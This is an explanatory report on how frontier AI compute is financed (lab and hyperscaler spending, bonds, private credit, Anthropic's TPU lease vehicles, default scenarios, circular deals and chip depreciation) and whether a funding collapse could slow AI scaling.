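# Could a funding collapse halt AI scaling? Profit expectations, an AI bubble and war

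## What does frontier AI cost, and who pays for it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies and company divisions that develop them are called AI labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs have improved their models largely by using more computing power, and their spending on it has grown fast. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports compiled in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Users pay part of these costs, and investors and lenders pay much of the rest because they expect profits later. If investors and lenders stopped expecting profits, or if a market crash or a war kept them from paying, labs would have less computing power than they had planned for, and AI might improve more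 slowly.

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, counted either in operations (single steps of arithmetic, abbreviated FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, converts them into equivalents of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and a frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, data centers and power equipment. This spending comes early and in large amounts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so switching off a finished one saves little.

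### Why budgets have to grow even as chips get cheaper

Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. Chips improve too, but nowhere near as fast, and the budget has to make up the difference:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

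AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that were the only saving, quadrupling compute in a year would require a lab to spend about 3.1 times as much (4 ÷ 1.3). The cost of training a frontier model has actually risen more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, which implies that each dollar bought between 1.6 and 2 times as many operations as the year before. Part of the extra saving probably comes from switching to lower-precision arithmetic, which labs cannot do every year. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

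On either figure, money does most of the work. A budget that grows 2.5-fold a year is 39 times as large after four years. With a flat budget, cheaper operations alone would let training compute grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, against the 4 or 5 of recent experience. OpenAI's figures fit the pattern. Its cloud bill rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the computing capacity at its disposal roughly quadrupled. (The comparison is loose, since the bill covers a whole year and the capacity is a count at year's end.)

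### Where a lab's compute goes

The final training run accounts for a small part of a frontier model's cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that the compute for a current frontier run costs about $500 million. It cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. For comparison, $500 million is about 3% of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025.

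The rest goes to inference and to experiments, in which researchers test methods before a big training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 research had the larger share, and most of it went to experiments, not final training runs.

Anthropic leans further toward research. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, which shows $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides this into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $0.64 billion for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own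 use of its models. So about two thirds went to work that no customer paid for directly. However, Anthropic had less compute than its customers wanted, which held down the serving share. Older figures in *AI in 2030* put inference at 60–80% of the compute at large AI developers, so there doesn't seem to be a standard split.

Inference and research depend on different people for funding. Inference for paying customers brings in money at once, and at Anthropic it brings in far more than it costs. Research brings in nothing until a later model sells, so it needs backers who are willing to wait. A lab that lost its backers could probably still afford a final training run of today's size, but it would have far fewer experiments to base the run on.

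### Who pays

Individual users pay for frontier AI through subscriptions, and companies pay for what they use. These fees do not yet cover every lab's costs, so investors fund the shortfall. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

The labs then pass most of the money on, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the machines they use. They rent mainly from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. These five held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Younger companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also rent out AI chips, which they buy mostly with debt. All these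 companies have to buy chips and construct buildings before they collect any rent. The upfront money ultimately comes from their shareholders, who forgo cash today, and from the banks, insurers and funds that lend against future rent.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier division, have a shorter funding chain because they are part of hyperscalers whose other businesses support them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now also rents some of its data center capacity to customers including Anthropic.

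The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab used at the end of 2025, along with the lab's compute bill where there is a separate one.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 (90% range) | Main source of machines | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | $16.3 billion in 2025; about $50 billion planned for 2026 |
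| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google | Part of Alphabet's budget |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Amazon and Google; in 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave | $6.8 billion in 2025; nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta | Part of Meta's budget |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Part of SpaceX's budget |

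The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the frontier lab, advertising systems and cloud customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own compute bills, which are clearly rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

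The companies that own the data centers spend much more than the AI labs do. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $140 billion, a total of $730 billion. These figures come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a tally on the German share-news site aktiencheck.de. Adding Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist AI cloud providers CoreWeave and Nebius brings the total to roughly $970 billion, although Oracle's figure is for the financial year ending in May 2027.

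That total is not quite the same as AI capex. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said only that most of the company's capex will go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The total also leaves out Chinese companies and the developers who borrow to build data centers for the labs, so the errors may roughly cancel. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) has total AI capex approaching $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers alone could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

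Epoch AI estimated in May that the five labs in the table probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It put OpenAI's share at 10–15%, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15–20%, and the share of those two plus xAI at 20–30%. The September estimates in the table broadly agree. They total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 12 to 16 million operating worldwide, depending on how long chips wait between sale and first use. That puts the five labs' share between 38% and 51%. The other chips probably run smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robots.

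This leaves the labs some room to grow without anyone building more compute, since they can outbid other users, but not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Only an economy that AI had already sped up dramatically could pay for that.

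So compute growth at the labs will probably slow within a few years even if investors stay confident. A fair estimate of a funding collapse's effect would use that slower growth as the baseline. Assuming that fivefold growth would otherwise continue indefinitely would overstate the effect.

### The claim that a loss of funding would slow AI

Bengio and colleagues write that investments of hundreds of billions of dollars have uncertain returns, and that if the revenue fails to appear, "companies may sharply reduce scaling investments". The fivefold yearly growth in training compute "would slow substantially", and further gains would have to come more from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. They consider this a potential limit on capabilities. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation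 and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the most pessimistic scenario, progress stalls, and a significant drop in AI investment is one possible cause.

The claim is conditional. Revenue has to fall short, companies have to respond by cutting back instead of pressing on, the cuts have to be large enough to reduce training compute, and better methods have to fail to make up for the loss. Bengio and colleagues do not say how likely the disappointment is, how deep a "sharp" cut would be or how many years it would last.

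In the best-known study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI examined in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the unavoidable delays inside very large computations. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the size of the run behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Power would be the first constraint to limit growth, followed by chip production. The study left out a thorough analysis of investment decisions, so it doesn't establish whether anyone would pay for such runs. Its estimate is sometimes mistaken for a forecast, but it is an upper limit based on physical and industrial constraints.

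In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI named investment as a key uncertainty and listed a broad economic downturn and war among the events that could disrupt the scaling trend. It still expected the trend to hold, mainly because the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers already supported scaling until about 2028. On that trend, the computing cluster for a leading model would cost around $200 billion by 2030.

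The most direct evidence on investors' willingness to pay comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), in which Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of loans for an Anthropic building program. Anthropic had announced the program when its annualized revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Hutcheson concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit on AI compute in the near term. That seems right for early 2026. But the evidence covers one borrower, in a year when its annualized revenue rose about fivefold in five months, and two much larger companies, Google and Broadcom, had promised to cover part of the lenders' losses. It doesn't show how the same lenders would behave after a bad year.

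### Share prices, spending and compute growth

People often use "AI crash" to mean several events that can happen separately, such as a fall in share prices and a cut in spending. A lower share price doesn't by itself reduce a company's budget, though the company raises less money from each new share it sells. Sometimes share prices fall because spending is rising. In July 2026, Alphabet raised its forecast for the year's capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and its shares fell 7.1% the next day. But when Amazon raised its own forecast to $220 billion a week later, investors welcomed the news, as NDTV Profit reported.

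If AI spending falls, it will usually fall later than share prices. Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its commitments total about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within a year, and it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If the stock market lost confidence in a lab in that position in December 2026, the lab could still be receiving new capacity in 2028, unless it broke its contracts.

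Compute growth can slow without a cut in spending, and it already has. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hyperscalers raised their capital spending every year during that period.

Spending can fall a long way while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, so roughly 13 million were new that year. If spending had then stayed flat and each dollar had bought 30% more computing power, the next year would have added about 17 million, increasing the stock by 87%. If spending had halved instead, the year would still have added almost 9 million, or 43%. These figures ignore chips that wear out. A cut of that size would be a disaster for chipmakers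 and their shareholders, while labs would see compute grow much more slowly than they were used to.

It therefore helps to define a funding pause by spending alone, as a period that begins when yearly spending on a technology falls below its previous peak and ends when spending passes that peak. Suppose the four largest hyperscalers spend their planned $730 billion in 2026. A pause would begin if they spent $700 billion in 2027, even with share prices at a record. If they spent $800 billion, there would be no pause, although compute growth would slow a good deal and share prices might well collapse.

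## How is the spending financed, and where could the money stop?

Together, the five hyperscalers now spend more on data centers than their operations bring in. In their latest quarter they put $230.4 billion into property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. A year earlier they spent $105.8 billion. Only Microsoft could pay for all of its spending with money from its own operations. The other four drew on savings or raised money from outside.

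AI labs and neoclouds depend far more heavily on outside money. Some of it comes under multi-year contracts, and some could disappear in one bad month. The sources below are listed roughly from most to least dependable, although money that lenders have already promised is safer than new money from the same lenders.

### Operating cash

Investors cannot withdraw a company's operating cash, which for most hyperscalers comes largely from advertising, shopping, software and ordinary cloud services. The five companies' operations generated about $199 billion in that quarter, enough to pay for 86% of what they spent without any outside funding.

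In a stricter comparison, the rating agency Moody's expects the five and CoreWeave to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, against $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. That cash flow would cover about 80% of the spending. The true share may be a little higher, because cash flow has probably grown since June.

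So if the hyperscalers could no longer raise money through bonds, share sales or private loans, as a group they would have to cut capital spending by perhaps a fifth. The cut would be uneven, because Microsoft would not spend its surplus on Oracle's data centers. It could also be larger, because a good part of the cloud companies' order backlog comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, as 莊 reports in *AI投資掏空自由現金流？*, and those labs rely on investors themselves. Boards may also decide to cut spending that their companies could still afford.

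The dependence on outside money will probably last for some years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* forecasts negative free cash flow at all five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. If a crash came before then, these companies would still need lenders.

### Bonds and share sales

The hyperscalers have turned mainly to bonds. They issued about $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to advisers writing on Mondaq. In 2026 they had raised $279 billion by early December, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

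They now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, up from less than 1% in 2024. These figures come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. JPMorgan expects companies to borrow $450 billion for AI in that market in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

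Bondholders can't normally ask for their money back early. Most of the bonds the hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. A loss of confidence would therefore affect sales of new bonds, including those issued to repay old ones.

Even then, the strongest companies could probably still borrow, but at higher interest rates. During the sell-off of autumn 2026, credit spreads (the extra interest lenders demand over the rate on a safe government bond) rose by a median of just 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Reuters found a rise of 1.78 points for Oracle, whose debt is large compared with the cash it generates. In July, Moody's had already rated Oracle Baa2, two steps above junk, with a negative outlook.

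Bonds and loans are the smaller part of what the hyperscalers owe. Moody's puts the five companies' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026. It puts their other commitments at $2.8 trillion, most of which is not counted in adjusted debt. These commitments include about $1 trillion of data center leases that have not started. A lease becomes a liability in a company's accounts only when it starts, so debt will rise over the next few years even if the companies sign nothing new.

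AI labs raise much of their money by selling shares. Nobody has to buy them, so this funding can stop faster than any kind of lending. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, while OpenAI has put off its own until 2027. Labs never have to repay money raised from shares, so a lab that sold shares just before a crash would be in a far better position than one that had planned to sell them just after.

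### Special purpose vehicles, private credit and neoclouds

A hyperscaler that doesn't want more debt in its own accounts can have its partners set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one deal, to borrow instead. The vehicle raises some money from shareholders, borrows the rest and builds or buys a data center. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and it may add a guarantee. Its rent repays the lenders. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on an obligation much like debt but doesn't report most of it as debt.

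Lenders to a vehicle are repaid only from that one project, so they lose money if the builder finishes late or the tenant leaves. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) notes that many of the long leases have exit clauses. It also warns that the companies disclose little about the terms, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

Much of the money for these vehicles comes from private credit funds, which lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. Direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some take money from individual investors, who can ask to withdraw it. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have all limited such withdrawals (The New Arab, *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*, April 2026). A fund that is selling loans to pay investors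 back is unlikely to make new ones.

Insurers are steadier lenders because they hold money against policies that run for decades. Apollo, for example, owns the insurer Athene. It therefore matters to a borrower whose money a private credit firm is lending. Borrowers may also struggle to refinance old loans. Many private loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, and about 17% of the 607 borrowers that Moody's tracks have used terms that let them add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

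Neoclouds borrow against their chips. According to an advisory article on Mondaq, chips are poor collateral because newer models soon outperform them, nobody knows what they will sell for in a few years, and today's shortage keeps their price high. The article suggests that lenders charge more, lend for shorter periods and lend less per dollar of chips.

Still, lenders much prefer chips to no security. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% at the start of December, but the company expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan secured on Nvidia chips. That loan would cover more than 90% of the related capital spending, and CoreWeave plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027. Unsecured borrowing is therefore in effect already closed to CoreWeave, but it can still borrow against its chips, even though that kind of lending looks fragile in theory.

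Lenders seem to care more about a data center's tenant than about the building. Reuters found that over the same three months, spreads rose by 0.61 points for a data center company whose tenant is Amazon and by 2.9 points for one whose tenant is CoreWeave.

In a crash, funding would probably stop in roughly this order: unsecured neocloud bonds, stock market listings of unprofitable labs, project loans that depend on a weak tenant, loans secured by chips, financing vehicles backed by a strong company, hyperscalers' bonds, and finally operating cash.

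### How Anthropic financed $34.5 billion of chips

In June 2026 lenders agreed to finance more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for Anthropic. Broadcom helps Google design the chips and supplies the equipment. The investment firm Apollo (2026) called the deal "the largest private financing ever executed". Epoch AI has traced how the financing works.

Anthropic first committed to lease the chips for five years. A special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy the racks (cabinets full of chips). Anthropic's lease payments go toward paying the interest and repaying the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

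The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches. The A1 tranche lends $6 billion at one percentage point above the yield on US government bonds, and the A2 tranche lends $24 billion at 5.75%. Both are senior, so they are repaid first. The junior B tranche lends $4.5 billion at 8.5% and is repaid only from what is left.

Broadcom has promised to cover losses on the two senior tranches, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. This promise, called a backstop, costs Broadcom nothing upfront and makes the loan cheaper because lenders know Broadcom's record far better than Anthropic's. The backstop is worth at most the 2.75-point difference between A2 and B to lenders, since part of that difference exists because A2 is repaid before B.

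The lenders release the money to the vehicle in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

To repay the whole debt over five years, the lease payments would have to average a little over $8 billion a year, assuming a rate of about 5% on A1. That is close to what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first half of 2026. But yearly payments of that size are much easier to make than a single payment of $34.5 billion, and customers can use the chips while Anthropic pays for them.

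The buildings have separate loans. Companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a data center operator, will rent the data centers and sublease the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Despite that promise, the interest rate on the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, is 7.75%. Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson suggests that lenders are charging this rate because construction could be delayed and Google's promise is limited.

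Hutcheson's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on compute rests largely on these two sets of loans. Investors lent $4.5 billion with no backstop, and if Anthropic pays on time, its record should make later loans easier to get. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but one successful deal is weak evidence that 20 more would find lenders. At the first deal's price, the expansion would require up to $690 billion for equipment alone, well above the $450 billion that JPMorgan expects the whole investment-grade market to lend for AI in 2027.

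On October 26, with AI bonds already falling, Anthropic announced a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance another vehicle for Broadcom equipment. Broadcom's backstop covers only the gap between the racks' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, whereas in June it applied to 87% of the debt. Lenders accepted more of Anthropic's own risk than in June, although they may have charged more interest for it. This supports Hutcheson's view, at least for a lab whose revenue is growing.

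### What would happen if Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic defaulted on the June deal, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale would go first to the senior lenders, with Broadcom covering any shortfall, and then to the junior lenders if any was left.

The table shows this for a default at the worst moment, when all $34.5 billion has been paid out and none of it repaid. It excludes missed interest and the costs of selling.

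| Racks sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose if Broadcom can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the debt ($31.0 billion) | $3.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60% ($20.7 billion) | $4.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 30% ($10.4 billion) | $4.5 billion | $19.7 billion | $19.7 billion |

As long as Broadcom can pay, the senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion. The junior lenders lose almost everything once the sale price drops below about 87% of the debt.

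A fall in chip prices would not trigger any of this by itself, since Anthropic would owe the same rent. But it would make new loans smaller and more expensive, and it would increase the losses from any later default. A fall in prices and a default would probably come together, because a lab is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and few buyers would then want a gigawatt of second-hand racks. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA points out that TPUs are also harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. The bottom row of the table is therefore a better guide to a real default than the top row.

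Anthropic has some protection before it reaches that point. Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion toward its lease payments, in notes that Broadcom can convert into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the notes convert at a discount. After some kinds of default, Anthropic could lose access to this money when a large part of the lease falls due at once, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The loan would therefore help with a mild shortfall, but Anthropic might not be able to rely on it if the shortfall were severe.

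If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose sales while paying out on its promises, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. If both deals were fully drawn and the racks sold for 30% of the debt, Broadcom would owe about $46 billion. It projects $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, so it could probably survive that bill in a normal year, but it would be harder in a year when Anthropic defaulted. Bond investors seem to have noticed the risk, as Broadcom's bonds carry the highest median spread of the five chipmakers that Reuters examined, at 1.23 percentage points.

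The chips would still exist after a default, and Broadcom or a buyer could run them for someone else. At Lake Mariner, Google could take over the lease on the building. The default would mostly move compute from Anthropic to other companies, quite possibly to Google, which has its own frontier lab. The harm to total compute would come later, because lenders would refuse the next deal.

### Which spending would continue after a crash

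Contracts would keep a lot of money flowing for a while. In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable whether or not it used the capacity (Reuters, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No, except in a default |
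| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No; it must make up any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | No, unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely yes, at 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's total commitments have since grown to $895 billion, but it can honor them only if it has the money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, against revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second-quarter pace. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September. If its revenue stopped growing and all of it went to those five deals, that reserve would cover the shortfall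 for about two and a half years, though renegotiation would surely start sooner.

The lenders to the June vehicle have also committed their money in advance, so they should keep releasing it as racks arrive if Anthropic meets its obligations. Builders that already have loans would normally finish their data centers. Customers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers can make in 2027 and 2028, and some would struggle to back out.

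Other spending could stop within months. Labs would postpone share sales, and Anthropic could give notice on its SpaceX capacity. Neoclouds without a secured loan would stop ordering chips. Developers would drop sites that had neither a tenant nor financing. Hyperscalers would use their exit clauses and cut the part of next year's budget they had not yet committed, though outsiders can't tell how large that part is. Moody's figure of $2.8 trillion in commitments suggests that much of the spending is fixed, but it covers many years and may include leases that tenants can end early.

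Long-term contracts keep compute growing after a crash but also make the losses larger. BIS argues that shortages of chips and electricity push companies to lock in capacity years ahead, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

### When suppliers fund their own customers

In circular financing, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI lab or a neocloud, which promises to buy chips or computing power from the investor. For example, the chipmaker AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion.

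Anthropic has to find at least $15 billion elsewhere, so this isn't simply a company paying itself. The IMF's figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. In October 2026 the IMF examined 14 deals since 2023 and counted about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. Customers promised to spend almost five dollars for each dollar of equity. Most of that money has to come from lenders, other investors or people who use AI.

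Circular deals still make a downturn worse, because the investor loses in several ways at once. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk": the investments "depreciate in value precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". If a lab's sales fall short, its supplier's shares in the lab lose value, the lab orders fewer chips, and lenders may call on the supplier's guarantees. The supplier then has less cash for its other customers, some of which depend on it in the same way.

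The losses could spread further. BIS expects that if hyperscalers cut their spending sharply, many borrowers along the supply chain would struggle to repay their debts. It is particularly worried about the engineering and construction firms that build data centers, whose finances are comparatively weak. Their lenders include private credit funds, which borrow from banks and have ties to insurers. A bank that had never lent to an AI company could therefore lose money and tighten credit for all its borrowers.

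Two things may limit this risk. The IMF considers the investors in the 14 deals generally sound, and a supplier has a strong interest in keeping a large customer in business, so it might accept lower rent rather than let one fail. But a supplier's guarantee only moves the risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School has noted that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the danger in the wider financial system.

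Officials have become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that the boom was financed mainly by equity, so a correction need not spread to the financial system (Realtid, *IMF*). In January 2026 *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described companies shifting from cash to debt but judged the risks moderate. In April the IMF still called the effect on financial stability modest, though it expected firms that relied on circular financing to suffer if AI investment slowed. By October it was warning that growing debt could turn a slowdown into forced selling across markets.

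In the IMF's scenario, a reversal of AI investment does fairly little damage to the world economy, lowering global output by as much as 0.4% and total investment by 1.3% by 2028. Those figures are averages over the whole economy, and most of the loss would fall on the companies that build and rent out compute.

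## How much must AI earn to repay the investment?

Investors in data centers get their money back only if the machines earn enough before newer chips make them obsolete. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single gigawatt of capacity.

### What one gigawatt has to bring in

Suppose a gigawatt costs $50 billion. Chips account for $35 billion and last five years, while buildings, cooling and power equipment account for $15 billion and last 20. If the owner repays each part in equal yearly amounts over its life, the payment is

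yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 10%, each dollar spent on chips requires 26.4 cents a year and each dollar spent on buildings requires 11.7 cents. That makes $11.0 billion a year before power and staff.

| Interest rate | Chip life | Chips, per year | Buildings, per year | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | $9.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $11.0 billion |
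| 15% | 5 years | $10.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 10% | 3 years | $14.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 10% | 7 years | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |

Chip life matters more than the interest rate here. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% adds $1.8 billion a year, while shortening chip life from five years to three adds $4.8 billion. The interest rate would have to reach almost 23% to add as much. Over such short periods, most of each payment goes toward the price of the chips rather than interest. Even an interest-free loan for the chips would require $7 billion a year over five years, or $11.7 billion a year over three.

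The $50 billion per gigawatt is a round figure toward the high end of estimates. The consulting firm McKinsey's central forecast is $5.2 trillion for 125 gigawatts, or about $42 billion per gigawatt, according to LineaEDP's *AI e Data Center*. Chips and other computing hardware account for 60% of that. Epoch AI's estimate was $38 billion. Anthropic's loans suggest a cost between these estimates and $50 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of TPUs and about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, and the builders presumably added their own money. With McKinsey's cost and split, the yearly requirement at 10% falls from $11.0 billion to about $8.5 billion.

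Most of the lenders in those deals charge between 5.75% and 8.5% interest. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, so 10% seems a fair average for a project funded by both.

The table excludes running costs, which Epoch AI puts at $0.9 billion a year. Adding them would bring the first row to $11.9 billion. An owner who could rent out only 80% of the capacity would have to charge a quarter more for it to earn the same revenue.

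Companies are spending roughly $1 trillion on AI in 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that buys 20 gigawatts of capacity, which will have to bring in about $240 billion a year once it is running. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend something like $90 billion a year on compute, and part of that pays for capacity from earlier years. The hyperscalers' own products and their other customers would have to supply the rest.

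### The dispute over depreciation

Chips usually still work after three years, but they earn little because newer chips do the same work for less money. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, competition should push the rent on an old chip down by about 23% a year. An owner who wanted a 10% return over five years would need $13.9 billion from the chips in the first year, falling to $4.9 billion in the fifth. Including the buildings, the owner would need $15.7 billion in the first year, almost the same as if the chips earned a constant rent and lasted three years.

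A long lease at a fixed rent moves this risk from the owner to the tenant, as Anthropic's five-year TPU leases do.

Companies that own chips also have to choose how many years to count them as lasting, because reported profits are reduced by depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected life. For $35 billion of chips, the charge is $5.8 billion a year over six years or $11.7 billion a year over three. The company has already spent the same amount of cash in both cases, but the longer life makes its profits look better.

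Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were inflating their profits in this way. He pointed out that Nvidia replaces its chips with new models every two or three years. Nvidia answered that its customers assume the chips last four to six years because they use them for that long.

If Burry is right, companies will record the losses late and all at once. A company that assumed its chips would last six years but found them worthless after three would still have $17.5 billion per gigawatt on its books, and would have to write it off.

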